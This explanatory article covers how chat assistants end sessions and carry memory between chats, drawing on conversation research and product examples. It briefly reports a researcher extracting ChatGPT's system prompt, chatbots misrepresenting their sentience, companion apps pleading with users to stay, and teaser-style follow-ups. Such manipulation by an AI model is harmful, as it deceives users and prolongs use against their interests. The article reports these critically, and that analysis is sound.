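# Persistent memory and ongoing relationships in chat assistants

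## What is a chat session, and what brings it to an end?

A chat assistant is a computer program that replies to written or spoken messages in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue any text it receives. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are general-purpose assistants, which their makers sell for tasks ranging from drafting letters to explaining blood tests. Companion apps, such as Replika, use similar technology, but their makers sell them for friendship, romance or emotional companionship.

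General-purpose assistants began as tools for separate tasks, and each chat started from nothing. Many now carry information from one chat to the next and show users a stable name, tone and character (a persona). Some keep working while the user is away, or message the user first. A chat about a task often has a natural end, when the user has what they came for, but an ongoing relationship has no obvious equivalent. This raises the question of whether continuity removes that ending, and what users gain or lose if it does.

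A session is one conversation between a user and an assistant, from the opening message to the last reply. A thread, the transcript that an app keeps under one heading, can hold many sessions. *Mitigating the Carbon Footprint of Chatbots as Consumers* (2025) notes that one long thread may feel intuitive to some users, because a chatbot resembles a human conversation partner, and that pauses between messages are an unreliable sign of a change of topic. Anyone who counts sessions in a log therefore has to pick a rule, such as starting a new session after a set number of minutes without a message, and the rule will put some boundaries in the wrong place.

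### Why a model keeps nothing between chats

A language model continues the text it is given in a request, and by default the next request starts with no trace of that exchange. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers, describes the interface as stateless by default, which means that the programmer sends the full conversation again with each new message. If a user says hello, gets a greeting back and then asks how language models work, the second request has to contain the hello, the greeting and the new question. According to the same guide, the programmer can also include earlier assistant messages that Claude never wrote, and the model will continue from them.

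Even within a single session, the surrounding software has to rebuild the continuity at every turn by resending the earlier messages. OpenAI's developer documentation illustrates this with a knock-knock joke, which works only if the program supplies the earlier lines each time. The context window limits how much can be resent. It is the largest number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that one request can use, counting both input and output. Long threads also take more computation, since the old messages are sent again with every new one. For that reason, *Mitigating the Carbon Footprint of Chatbots as Consumers* advises users to start a new chat whenever the topic changes.

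By default, a language model starts each chat without any information from earlier ones. For an assistant to use on Tuesday what the user wrote on Monday, the product has to store Monday's text and include it, or a summary of it, in Tuesday's request. Information that a product stores from earlier chats and gives to the model in later ones is called cross-session memory. Companies build it in several ways.

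### How a chat stops

The psychologist Schroeder (2021) writes in *Ending Conversation is a Fraught Endeavor* that a conversation continues until one person, both people or an external event ends it. Because an assistant ordinarily replies to every message, a chat with one ends when the user stops or is interrupted. Users stop because they have finished the task or have given up after a run of poor answers. Interruptions include a phone call or a train arriving. Only finishing the task counts as a natural ending, where the chat stops because the user has what they came for.

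In a log, all of these look like a last reply followed by silence. Few users say goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) found farewells in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot for small talk, in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations on an app called Flourish, and in 11.8% of 2,198 conversations from a dataset on loneliness. The share rose with the number of messages and passed half in the most engaged exchanges. Goodbyes are presumably even rarer when a user only wants help with a quick task, such as writing a spreadsheet formula.

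### How people close conversations with each other

Ending a conversation with another person takes work. The classic analysis is *Opening up Closings* (1973), by the sociologists Schegloff and Sacks, which draws largely on recorded telephone calls. It starts from the turn-taking rule that when one speaker finishes, another may start. If people only followed this rule, the conversation would never end. A speaker can't simply fall silent either, because the other person will hear the silence as part of the conversation and take it for anger or brusqueness. The two have to reach a point together where one stops and the other does not treat that as a cue to talk.

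People end a conversation in steps. One speaker says "We-ell" or "O.K." and adds nothing, which passes the turn and gives the other a chance to raise anything still unsaid. If the other passes too, the closing has begun. An exchange of goodbyes completes it. Both goodbyes are needed because the second shows that its speaker has understood the first and agrees. Either person can reopen the talk at any step. In one conversation with an eighty-five-page transcript, the first possible move towards closing came on page twenty.

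Schegloff and Sacks also distinguish two ways in which talk leaves a topic. In a "monotopical" conversation, such as a student's visit to an instructor's office hours, both parties expect from the start to deal with one matter, and finishing it gives them an occasion to close. In other talk, topics shade into each other. Each remark fits the last but shifts the focus a little, so no obvious point to leave appears. With a chat assistant, a request for a recipe is close to the office visit, while a chat that moves from the recipe to childhood dinners and then to a quarrel with one's mother is an example of shading.

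People who close a conversation jointly often don't end it when they want to, according to research by Adam Mastroianni and colleagues (2021). *Do conversations end when people want them to?*, Mastroianni's account of the research on Experimental History, describes two studies. In the first, 806 people answered an online survey about their latest conversation, usually with someone close to them. Only 17% said that it had ended when they first felt ready, 48% said that it had gone on too long, and 34% had never felt ready for it to end. The second study paired 366 people in a laboratory and let them talk for between one and 45 minutes. Other tasks filled the rest of the hour, so ending the conversation early didn't let anyone go home sooner. The researchers had to interrupt 57 of the 183 pairs at the time limit. Among people who ended their own conversations, 16% finished when they wanted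 to, and the average gap between desired and actual length was seven minutes, or 46% of the conversation.

Harvard Gazette's *Know why conversations either seem too short or too long?* reports that only about 2% of conversations ended when both partners wanted. Mastroianni attributes this to a coordination problem. The partners' preferred end times were ten minutes apart on average, and each person's guess about the other's preference was off by nine minutes.

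Schroeder objects that the wish to leave may be momentary boredom. Mastroianni's team asked a further sample about this, and 91% said that once they felt ready to leave, the feeling lasted until the end of the conversation. A reply in The Conversation (2021) accepts the numbers but offers the more favourable interpretation that in the other 98% of conversations, people respond to each other's cues until they can part without giving offence. The two interpretations are compatible, since courtesy may well be worth a few extra minutes.

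A chat with an assistant removes most of the coordination problem, because the user doesn't have to guess what a partner wants and can close the laptop in the middle of a reply. That ought to help people like the 48% who stayed too long. But for people like the 34% who never felt ready to stop, a conversation with another person ends anyway when the partner has to go or some outside event interrupts. An assistant never has to go, so the user loses both a reason to linger and an outside limit.

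### The argument that task-based chat limits itself

With no partner to bring things to a close, the task has to do it. A task does this by supplying a stopping cue, which is anything in an activity that prompts a person to stop, such as the end of a chapter. The case for thinking that task-based chat resists overuse rests on four premises:

1. People open a chat with a goal.
2. The assistant can meet that goal within the session.
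3. Meeting the goal is a stopping cue.
4. An endless feed of posts or videos has no such cue.

If all four hold, a person using an assistant for tasks should find it easier to stop than a person scrolling through a feed. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI writes that it cares less about time spent than about whether users leave "having done what you came for", and that less time in the product is often a sign of success.

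Decent evidence suggests that many chats have a goal and reach it. *ShareChat* (2025) used a language model to identify what users wanted in real conversations on five platforms and to judge whether they got it. The median conversation contained one or two intentions, depending on the platform. Rates of full completion were 67% for Perplexity, a search assistant, 77% for Gemini, 83% for ChatGPT and 88% for Claude. These rates measure whether the model judged that a reply addressed a request, which is different from whether the user felt finished.

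There is less evidence on whether people then stop. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) gave five participants up to 20 minutes to discuss an open-ended question with ChatGPT before writing an essay, and told them to stop whenever they felt ready. All five reached a natural stopping point well before time ran out. This supports the argument, because the question had no single right answer that could have ended the chat. But the sample was very small, and the participants may have stopped because they still had an essay to write.

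The contrast with feeds is easier to support. A task has its own purpose and boundary, while feeds lack these cues and researchers have spent years designing them. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists several of these designs. One separates new posts from those the reader has already seen and tells the reader when there are no new ones left. Another, a Facebook extension, asks users why they opened the site and keeps showing them their answer.

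Some people start a chat without a goal, which weakens the premise about goals. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) tried to label whether the user's main task was complete by the end of each conversation. Two human annotators agreed on only 62% of the sample, a kappa of 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers looked at the chats their model had marked "incomplete", they found that most had no concrete task, and in some the user had written only "Hi". They therefore treated completion as a rough measure of how concrete the task was. If two careful readers cannot tell whether a task is done, the user may not always know either, and then completing it would not prompt them to end the chat.

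A chat may also continue after the user has met their goal. *How Managers Perceive AI-Assisted Conversational Training for Workplace Communication* (2025) contrasts workplace talk, which has goals and therefore natural stopping points, with chatbots such as ChatGPT, whose designers built them to carry on a conversation indefinitely. In Schegloff and Sacks's terms, a user's "O.K., thanks" offers the assistant a free turn, which it always takes, and the conversation reopens if its reply proposes a next step.

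A chat with no task to complete can drift on for a long time. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the logs of people whose chats had fed delusions. Some had exchanged tens of thousands of messages, in hundreds of conversations, within months. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long as it did after other messages. After the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, it continued for more than 50% longer. These are extreme cases and the figures are correlations, so people already inclined to chat for a long time may be the ones who turn to romance.

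Even if every premise is true, the argument applies only to the length of a session, not to the number of sessions. Someone who finishes thirty small tasks a day has met thirty stopping cues and may still be using the assistant too much. In the same post as its remark about less time, OpenAI writes that it tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. The post also announced reminders to take a break during long sessions. These reminders are artificial stopping cues, and OpenAI would have little need for them if chats reliably ended on their own.

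So the argument is sound for a bounded request, such as a translation or a formula, but weaker when the goal is less clearly bounded. It is weakest for an ongoing task with no end point, such as managing a diary or staying fit. Whether memory weakens it further is a separate question, because an assistant can remember a user's details from earlier sessions and still finish the current task.

### Encounters and relationships

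Memory changes what kind of interaction a chat is, and research on customer service has terms for the difference. *Distinguishing between service relationships and encounters* (Gutek and colleagues, 1999) defines a service relationship as repeated contact between a customer and the same provider, and a service encounter as contact with a different provider each time. Someone who goes to a regular hairdresser has a service relationship, while someone who rings a call centre has a series of encounters, however often they ring.

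In the study of animal and human behaviour, an interaction takes up a limited span of time, and a relationship is a series of interactions between individuals who know each other. Each interaction must also affect the ones that follow, even if it only confirms how things stand. People in a relationship also act with future dealings in mind, giving something up now for a later benefit. Relationships differ in breadth as well. Two business colleagues may share one kind of activity and a married couple dozens, and people who share more kinds of activity have more ways of affecting each other.

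An assistant without memory does not fit neatly into either of Gutek's categories. The user meets the same name and manner every time, as with the hairdresser, but nothing the user said last week affects today's replies, as with the call centre. Any continuity comes from the user's habits and expectations. With cross-session memory, earlier chats also shape later replies. Because people use a general-purpose assistant for help with matters as different as tax forms, cooking and grief, the resulting series of interactions can be unusually broad.

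Ongoing relationships with a chat assistant may not need endings in the ordinary sense. Schegloff and Sacks restrict their account of closings to conversations that end a state of talk. They describe members of a household in their living room, colleagues who share an office and passengers in a car as being in a "continuing state of incipient talk". Their talk lapses and resumes without new greetings or goodbyes. A user who keeps an assistant open on a phone all day, with the morning's exchange still in its context, is in a similar position. The user can pause and then speak again without needing a new reason.

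People can have such a relationship with a colleague for years without harm, so a relationship with an assistant is not in itself a sign of trouble. The concepts of attachment and dependence help to identify when it might be. Attachment is an emotional bond, which researchers measure, for instance, by how sad a person would be at separation. Dependence is continued reliance that the user finds hard to reduce or that displaces other support, whether or not the user still enjoys it. Either can occur without the other. A programmer may be unable to get through a working day without an assistant but feel nothing for it, while someone who chats with a companion app once a week may grieve when the company shuts it down. Hours of use measure neither, since a person can spend all day on an assistant during a busy month and easily stop when the work is done.

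## How does an assistant carry a user from one chat to the next?

Products with cross-session memory differ in what they store, who decides to store it, and when they give it back to the model.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to check a CV on a Friday and mentions, "I have a job interview on Tuesday." A week later, after the interview, the user opens a new chat and asks for help with a thank-you note. Without memory, the assistant receives only the request for a note. It can ask who the note is for, or write a general note with gaps for the names. Whether it can do better depends on how the product handled the sentence about the interview.

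### Saved notes

The simplest method is a list of short notes about the user. During a chat, the model can call a tool (a program outside the model) that writes a note to the user's account, and the software puts the list into later chats. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) announced a test of such notes, called saved memories, on 13 February 2024. Only a small share of users had the feature at first, but by September it was available to both free and paying users.

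In *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, a 2025 post on Embrace The Red, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reports that the notes go into ChatGPT's system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's first message. He got ChatGPT to print the prompt, and the notes appeared there as a numbered list with dates, in entries such as "The user lives in Seattle."

A note about the interview would carry Friday's date and wording like "User has a job interview on Tuesday". But ChatGPT might never write it. According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI instructs the model not to save short-lived facts unless the user asks. Saved notes also become outdated, as OpenAI concedes in *Dreaming*, a 2026 post about a newer system. A week later, the model would have to compare the note's date with the current one, or it might wish the user luck for an interview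 that was already over.

Dash and colleagues also examined what ChatGPT saves in practice. They recruited users with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, who requested their data from OpenAI under European privacy law and donated it. Of the 80 people whose records they examined, 65 had saved entries, 2,050 in total. To find out whether the user had asked for each entry, the researchers searched the user's preceding message for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". Only 84 entries (4%) followed such a message, and ChatGPT created the other 96% without a detected request.

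A keyword search misses requests that users phrase in other ways, so the true share of unrequested entries may be somewhat lower. Users may also have known about entries they didn't request, because ChatGPT has shown a notice when it updates its notes since September 2024. Still, only 25 of the 80 users had ever asked for an update, so most were not managing the list by hand.

The researchers used another language model, GPT-4o, to classify the entries, and it labeled 52% of them as containing psychological information. One entry recorded that the user feared failure, especially in major career decisions. But this broad category includes desires, intentions and beliefs as well as emotions, and "desires" covers ordinary preferences and goals, so the figure doesn't mean that half the entries recorded something painful or private.

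OpenAI had said it was steering ChatGPT away from saving health details unless users asked it to, yet 35% of participants had health details in their notes. GPT-4o's labels for personal data matched those of human annotators 74% of the time, so such percentages are approximate.

Dash and colleagues judged that 84% of the saved ChatGPT memories they studied were based directly on what the user had said. Their study covers only saved memories, which since 2025 have been just one part of what ChatGPT carries from one chat to the next.

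### Summaries of past chats

On 10 April 2025, OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory for paying users to all their past conversations, including those ChatGPT had saved no notes about. On 3 June, free users received a lighter version that covered recent conversations.

Rehberger's printout shows how this worked in the spring of 2025. Besides the dated notes, the system prompt contained a profile of the user. It listed presumed preferences about answers, topics from conversations more than a year old, and facts such as the user's name and occupation. It also contained usage statistics, including the number of days the user had been active in the past month. Another list covered about 40 recent chats, giving the date, a short title and every message the user had typed in each, but not ChatGPT's replies.

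Rehberger tested whether ChatGPT could also search older chats by asking it about three specific conversations from about a year earlier. It found none of them. This evidence is the model's own output, which can include made-up details, but Rehberger got similar results from two accounts.

Under this system, the sentence about the interview would still be in the prompt a week later, word for word, if the user had started fewer than about 40 other chats since. The prompt would show that the user had asked about a CV but not what advice the model had given. After more chats than that, the sentence would have dropped off the list, and perhaps only a line such as "User is looking for a new job" would remain in the profile.

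A summary that goes into every chat can also affect unrelated requests. In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) describes asking for a picture of a dog in a pelican costume. ChatGPT added a large sign for Half Moon Bay, the California town where Willison lives, and explained that he had mentioned the place before.

The summaries come from a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming, which condenses past chats. In June 2026 OpenAI began to release a version that also revises its earlier summaries as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. Similarly, "has a job interview on Tuesday" could become "had a job interview on 10 November" before the user asks for the thank-you note. The summary can't include how the interview went until the user writes about it.

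Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports the results of OpenAI's internal tests comparing the 2025 memory system with the new one. Accuracy on questions whose right answer changes over time rose from 52.2% to 75.1%, recall of facts from 67.9% to 82.8%, and adherence to the user's preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%.

OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* now lists uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, as well as chats, among the possible sources for ChatGPT's memory. If a user asks for a thank-you note after an interview and the invitation is in a connected mailbox, ChatGPT may be able to address the note to the right person without being given the name. According to the same page, ChatGPT looks for earlier context when this is likely to improve the answer, rather than searching the user's history for every reply.

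Other companies added memory during the same period. In February 2025, Google began letting paying Gemini users refer back to earlier chats. Microsoft announced memory for Copilot that April, and Anthropic introduced it for Claude in stages between August and October.

### Retrieval of old passages

A summary has to leave things out, and it takes up room in the prompt even when it is irrelevant. The alternative is to keep many small pieces of past chats in a database and fetch only those that resemble the new message. Engineers call this retrieval. Sarin, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Memoria*, set out a complete design of this kind, which they developed at the investment company BlackRock. It would handle the interview as follows:

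1. On the first Friday, a language model extracts facts from the user's message as three-part statements, such as "user – has interview on – Tuesday".
2. The software stores each statement with the time and the original sentence. It also stores an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning, so that statements with similar meanings have similar numbers.
3. A week later, the software compares the request for a thank-you note with the embeddings of that user's stored statements and picks the closest ones.
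4. It gives newer statements more weight than older ones.
5. It puts the selected statements into the prompt along with the new request.

The weight falls exponentially with age. Such a function usually gives a statement of age *t* the weight e^(−λ*t*), where λ sets how fast the weight falls. If the weight halved every week, the statement about the interview would count for half as much on the second Friday and a sixteenth as much after four weeks. This helps when statements conflict. If the user later writes that the interview has moved to Thursday, the newer statement outranks the old one, although both remain in the database.

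Retrieval works well when the new request resembles the old sentence, as a request for a thank-you note to an interviewer does. But if the user writes "I can't sleep, what should I do?" on the Monday night before the interview, retrieval may not find the interview, which is the likely reason. A summary already in the prompt would have included it, but retrieval would probably have kept Half Moon Bay out of the picture of the dog.

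### Custom instructions, personas and projects

Users can also write the text that carries over. Custom instructions describe what the assistant should know and how it should answer, and they apply until the user changes them. They suit lasting preferences, such as short answers. Someone who added the interview would have to remember to remove it on Wednesday.

Persona settings give the assistant the same character in each chat. Meta's Muse, an assistant released in September 2026, lets users choose its name, avatar and manner of speaking, according to InfoCity's *Meta выпустила ИИ-агента Muse для повседневных задач* (2026), a Russian-language news report. These settings need not contain anything about the user's life, so an assistant could greet the user in the same teasing tone on both Fridays and have no record of the interview.

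Other settings limit which chats can use a piece of information. In ChatGPT, a project is a folder of related chats. In his 2025 post, Willison asked for a memory that stayed within a project, and OpenAI released one, called project-only memory, that August. With this setting, chats in the project can draw on each other but not on anything outside it, and chats outside cannot draw on them. If the user mentioned the interview in a "Job search" project with this setting, ChatGPT could use that information to write a thank-you note only in that project. By default, temporary chats neither use memory nor add to it.

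### Agents that keep their own files

All these methods run only when the user writes something. A persistent agent is an assistant that keeps its own files and goes on working between the user's visits. *Chatbots to always-on AI* (Shivam, 2026) explains that, besides a model and a transcript, such a product needs somewhere to run software, open websites and store files, and a way to keep track of unfinished work. The companies therefore give each agent access to a computer in their data centres, which keeps running when the user's phone is off.

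Google was the earliest of the three largest companies in this market, releasing Gemini Spark in the United States in May 2026 to subscribers on a $99.99-a-month plan. ETV Bharat's *Google Unveils Gemini Spark* (2026) describes three main functions. Tasks are jobs such as searching for internships, skills are reusable instructions such as how to imitate the user's writing style, and schedules start work at a set time or when a condition is met. For example, a user can have Spark turn the past week's emails into a to-do list every Monday at nine.

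In July, Google made Spark available on a cheaper plan in the United States and to its top subscribers in most other countries. Sharma (2026), in *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access*, lists the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Nigeria as exceptions.

Muse followed on 8 September in the United States and Canada. It keeps details from earlier exchanges to use in later tasks. It connects to email, calendars, payment services and smart-home devices, and asks for confirmation before important steps such as paying for tickets. It is available through WhatsApp and its own app, with a free version and paid plans at $20 and $100 a month.

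OpenAI introduced its agents, called dots, on 29 September. Users give a dot a goal, connect the apps it needs and define what it may do without asking. *OpenAI's Dots Dichotomy* (Siegler, 2026) contrasts the dots' cute, colourful faces with the office work for which OpenAI promoted them. A month after the launch, dots began texting some users unprompted. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe these texts as "updates that may be relevant for you". On 2 December OpenAI began extending dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month.

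A dot, OpenAI's personal agent, can draw on its user's earlier ChatGPT conversations. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reports that users can ask a dot not to use a piece of information but cannot delete individual memories. To clear what a dot has retained, they have to delete the dot itself.

An agent of this kind could treat the interview as an ongoing task. If the user had connected email and a calendar and given permission, the agent could find the address, check the trains on Tuesday morning and have a draft of the thank-you note ready that evening. The user would not have to open a chat on the second Friday.

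Usage figures for these agents are patchy. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in late October that more than 10 million people had started using Muse, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. About 25% of users used it daily, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*, and shopping was the most common use.

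The published user numbers cover the larger products that contain dots and Spark. RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers. Dots are available only on paid plans, so the subscriber figure is closer to an upper limit on their users than to a count of them. Associated Press' *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026) reports one billion users for the Gemini app, most of whom may never have opened Spark.

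### Memory, persona and initiative

Muse and dots combine three features that can exist separately. The first is memory of facts, where something from an earlier chat affects a later reply, as when the assistant brings up Tuesday's interview on the following Friday. The second is stability of persona, where the user meets the same name, tone and character each time, as when the assistant still uses the voice the user chose months ago. The third is initiative, where the assistant starts work or sends a message when the user hasn't just written to it, as when it texts on Tuesday evening to ask how the interview went.

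An assistant doesn't need much memory to take initiative. Free ChatGPT users can set up to three scheduled tasks, and a task that sends the weather forecast every morning needs only a place and a time. Memory without initiative is just as common, as in an ordinary chat where ChatGPT draws on an old conversation to answer a request.

OpenAI treats memory and timing as separate areas for improvement. In its December announcement, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026), it wrote that dots had become better at "remembering how you like to work" and, in another sentence, better at knowing when to check in. A dot might improve at one but not the other, for example by recalling every detail of a user's job search but still texting at a bad moment.

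Meta's figure of 25% doesn't show why Muse's daily users return. They may do so because Muse remembers them, because they like the character they set up, because it messages them, or just to check on an order. To isolate the effect of memory, a study would have to give two groups the same assistant, with the same persona and the same rules about messaging first, and turn memory on for only one group.

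## Does memory remove the ending of a task, or make it easier to begin again?

A session, a task, and a person's use of a product often end at different times. A session ends with the last reply. A task ends when the user has settled the matter, for instance by filing a tax form. Use of the product ends when the person stops coming back, whether they delete the account or just lose interest. One session can settle four small tasks, while buying a house may take fifty sessions, and people can abandon a product while many tasks are half done.

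Task-based chat is self-limiting, to the extent that it is, because finishing a task gives the user a reason to end the session. Memory could weaken that limit by keeping the session going after the task is done or, more likely, by bringing the user back later.

### What memory does to each ending

Users can still close the app when an assistant stores notes from earlier chats. The notes may well shorten a session, because the user can skip the background and go straight to the question. A detail from an earlier chat could also lead to a new subject and lengthen the session, but nothing about memory makes that the usual result.

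Memory has a clearer effect on the effort of starting. Suppose a woman with a complicated pension needs five minutes to explain it and one minute to ask each question. Without memory, she might save up her questions and hold two sessions a month, each with one explanation and five questions, for a total of 20 minutes. With memory, she can ask each question when it occurs to her, in ten one-minute sessions. She then opens the assistant five times as often but spends half as much time on it. But she may also start asking questions that weren't worth a five-minute explanation before, and if she asks thirty in all, she spends 30 minutes a month, more than she did without memory. A company could therefore truthfully report that its chats had become shorter even though its users were coming back far more often.

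Memory changes what the product has on record about a task, not whether the task is finished, and the record usually lacks the ending. People open a chat when they need help, but they have little reason to return and report how things turned out. If someone asks how to dry a phone that fell in the sink and the phone recovers, the record still says the phone is wet. OpenAI's newer memory system can work out that a trip to Singapore is over because the trip had a date, but a search for a flat has no date to work from. A product that draws on such records will tend to treat settled matters as open.

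A user who stops using the product loses the background it has stored, which is a reason to stay. But if the memory is bad, a user may give up on the assistant because they have to keep correcting it.

### A tax form, a job search and a chronic illness

A user with a salary and some freelance income wants to know which boxes of a tax form to fill in. Without memory, they describe both incomes, get an answer and file the form, then have to explain everything again a year later. With memory, the task still ends when they file the form, but next year's is quicker because they only have to mention what has changed. If they forget to mention that they gave up freelancing, the assistant may wrongly assume that they still do it.

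Help with a tax form can still lead to ongoing use of the product. ChatGPT's Finances feature, which OpenAI extended to free users in the United States on 2 October 2026, lets people connect their bank accounts and ask about spending, savings and investments. Paying users can also connect a credit report, which updates monthly and can trigger alerts about changes such as a new inquiry. Someone who came to fill in a form and then connects their accounts has moved from a task with a deadline to one that never finishes. They may be glad they did, since many people would benefit from watching their spending, but they didn't need to do it to complete the form.

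A job search ends only when the user accepts an offer or gives up. Without memory, the user has to paste in the CV and explain the situation for each application, or keep everything in one long thread as a substitute for memory. With memory, each application takes less effort to begin, so the user may send more of them. Either way, the search stays unfinished between sessions, and the user is aware of that without the assistant's help.

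The difference comes once the job search is over. A user who signs a contract has no particular reason to tell the assistant, so any weekly search for vacancies they set up keeps running, and suggestions that draw on past chats may still offer help with cover letters. For most people this is a small nuisance that one message can fix, but a user who had been content with the new job might start looking at vacancies again.

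Managing a chronic illness such as type 2 diabetes is a task with no end. Without memory, the user has to repeat the diagnosis, medication and latest blood results whenever they have a question, and may leave out an important drug. ChatGPT's Health feature, which OpenAI began to release to adults in the United States in July 2026, removes much of this work. Users can connect medical records and Apple Health data, follow trends and prepare for appointments. More than 70% of Health users let ChatGPT use the connected data without asking each time, so it can use those details in any chat where it treats them as relevant.

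Managing diabetes has no end point for memory to remove, but individual sessions can still end naturally. A user who asks "Can I take this cold remedy with my tablets?" can close the app once they have the answer. Blood tests and appointments are some months apart, whereas a display of sleep and activity data gives the user something new to ask about every morning. That may help a patient who is changing their habits but worry one whose condition is stable.

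One way to tell the cases apart is by whether the activity would continue if the user deleted the app. Managing diabetes would continue, and so would the job search until the user found a job. The tax form would be finished until the next year. If an activity continues only because the product keeps reminding the user about it, the product has reopened a finished task.

### What reopens a finished matter

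Stored memory has no effect until something uses it. The mildest prompts based on it appear when the user has already opened the app. Since August 2026, some paying ChatGPT users have seen home page suggestions that draw on their past conversations and connected tools. A greeting that mentions last week's project would work the same way. Such prompts give users a second task to consider besides the one they came to do.

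Assistants can end a reply by offering a next step, at a point where the user might otherwise stop. This doesn't require cross-session memory, since the current chat supplies enough material. Some offers help the user finish the task, such as telling someone who has completed a national tax form that their region requires another, which they may not know. Others add a task the user didn't have, such as turning the same tax advice into a poster. Some companion apps go much further and answer a goodbye with an appeal to stay.

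TechRadar's *I got tired of ChatGPT trying to bait me with follow-up questions* describes getting follow-up offers after every answer. The writer added a custom instruction telling ChatGPT to end replies cleanly and suggest nothing further unless asked. The offers became less frequent but didn't disappear. Because the instruction applied to every later chat, continuity between sessions helped sessions end in this case.

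OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* also record a change to this behaviour. An update on 16 March 2026 to GPT-5.3 Instant, then one of the models in ChatGPT, reduced "teaser-style phrasing" such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". OpenAI's own description of these phrases as teasers is good evidence that the pattern existed, but it doesn't show how many users stayed longer because of them. Earlier that month, OpenAI had promoted another model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, as needing "less back and forth" to deliver what the user asked for.

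In October 2026, OpenAI began testing a feature in Codex, its programming tool, that may suggest the user's next message in the text box after a reply. The feature is on by default for those in the test, but the user has to press a key to accept a suggestion and then send it. Halfway through a job, this saves typing. After the job is done, it can suggest a further request that the programmer hadn't thought of, much as an assistant might end a reply by offering more help, but worded as the user's own request.

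Scheduled updates bring up matters from earlier days. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Pulse in September 2025 for subscribers to its most expensive consumer plan. Until then, users had started every conversation in ChatGPT (Nairametrics, *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Pulse, an AI assistant for daily updates*, 2025). Pulse did research overnight and presented the results the next morning as illustrated cards. It worked only with memory turned on, so the link between memory and reopening a task is clearer here than with closing offers.

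OpenAI's examples for Pulse include both ongoing activities and ones that end. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Pulse* describes a user who once asked how to improve an urban garden. Pulse might later add tips as the season changed, or use a stored note that the user loves tomatoes to research the best variety for the space. The original question had an answer, but a garden needs attention every season, so the update may be welcome. Nairametrics mentions progress reminders for someone training for a triathlon. These make sense until the race, but afterwards they would either be useless or encourage the user to enter another.

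Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Pulse is here* took the less charitable view that the feature was meant to keep people chatting even when they had no question. Pulse's design partly supports both views. Unlike a feed, each morning's set of cards had an end. But the cards disappeared after a day unless the user saved them or started a chat from them, which gave people a reason to look every day.

OpenAI has since announced the end of Pulse and directed its users to scheduled tasks, which run at times the user chooses. This gives users more control over what the assistant brings up. Someone waiting for concert tickets can ask for a daily check and cancel it after buying them. But the help page also suggests asking for "daily suggestions based on my past chats and emails", a request that has no particular question or end point and leaves the product to choose topics from the stored material.

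OpenAI says on the same page that it saw "strong engagement with tasks" after adding them to Pulse, but it gives no figures. Engagement might mean that people set up many tasks, read the results or went on to chat about them, and these have different implications for whether a finished matter stays finished.

Messages that the assistant sends first can reach someone who hasn't opened the app. Unprompted texts from OpenAI's dots arrive in the phone's ordinary messaging app, alongside those from friends and family, and the dots use the same memory there as in ChatGPT. When a dot texts to ask how an interview went, it reopens the subject, but it also gives the user a chance to supply the outcome missing from its memory. If the user replies "I got the job", the dot can stop looking for vacancies. It could then drop the subject, or offer to plan the first week at work.

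When a persistent agent works in the background, a task can continue after the session ends. The agent may come back to the user when the task needs a decision or an approval, as Shivam describes for Meta's Muse. Each return begins a new exchange, but for a reason that comes from the user's own task. For example, few people would want an agent to buy a plane ticket without checking first.

Background work can also reduce visits. Since August, paying ChatGPT users have been able to set up tasks that respond to a new email or a change in another app, which OpenAI presents as a way to avoid "repeatedly checking for updates". Someone who would have checked ten times whether registration had opened now gets one message. Whether an agent increases or reduces contact depends on what it replaces and how readily it reports things the user didn't need to know.

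Products can also end a conversation themselves. In August 2026, OpenAI added a safeguard to voice conversations that run in the background on a phone. When a conversation no longer seems active, ChatGPT checks whether the user is still there and ends the session if nobody answers.

### Two weeks with an agent that remembers

A field study by Kexin Quan and colleagues provides counts of return visits. They built PAIR, an agent that talks users through everyday emotional events, and asked people to use it for 14 days. They describe the study in two papers, *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (September 2026) and *PAIR* (October 2026). Both report the same 19 participants, 1,093 sessions and 10,953 turns of conversation, so they count as one piece of evidence.

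PAIR's memory was a summary of at most 150 words. A language model rewrote it after each evening session, and the software included it in later conversations. It covered recurring concerns, recent corrections, the results of earlier advice and the previous four days. In each session, the participant described an event, rated their feelings, had a guided conversation and rated their feelings again. The median session lasted less than three minutes.

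Participants averaged 4.1 sessions a day, with no reliable trend over time. The estimated daily change was close to zero. Compounded from the first day to the last, its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 21%, so the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

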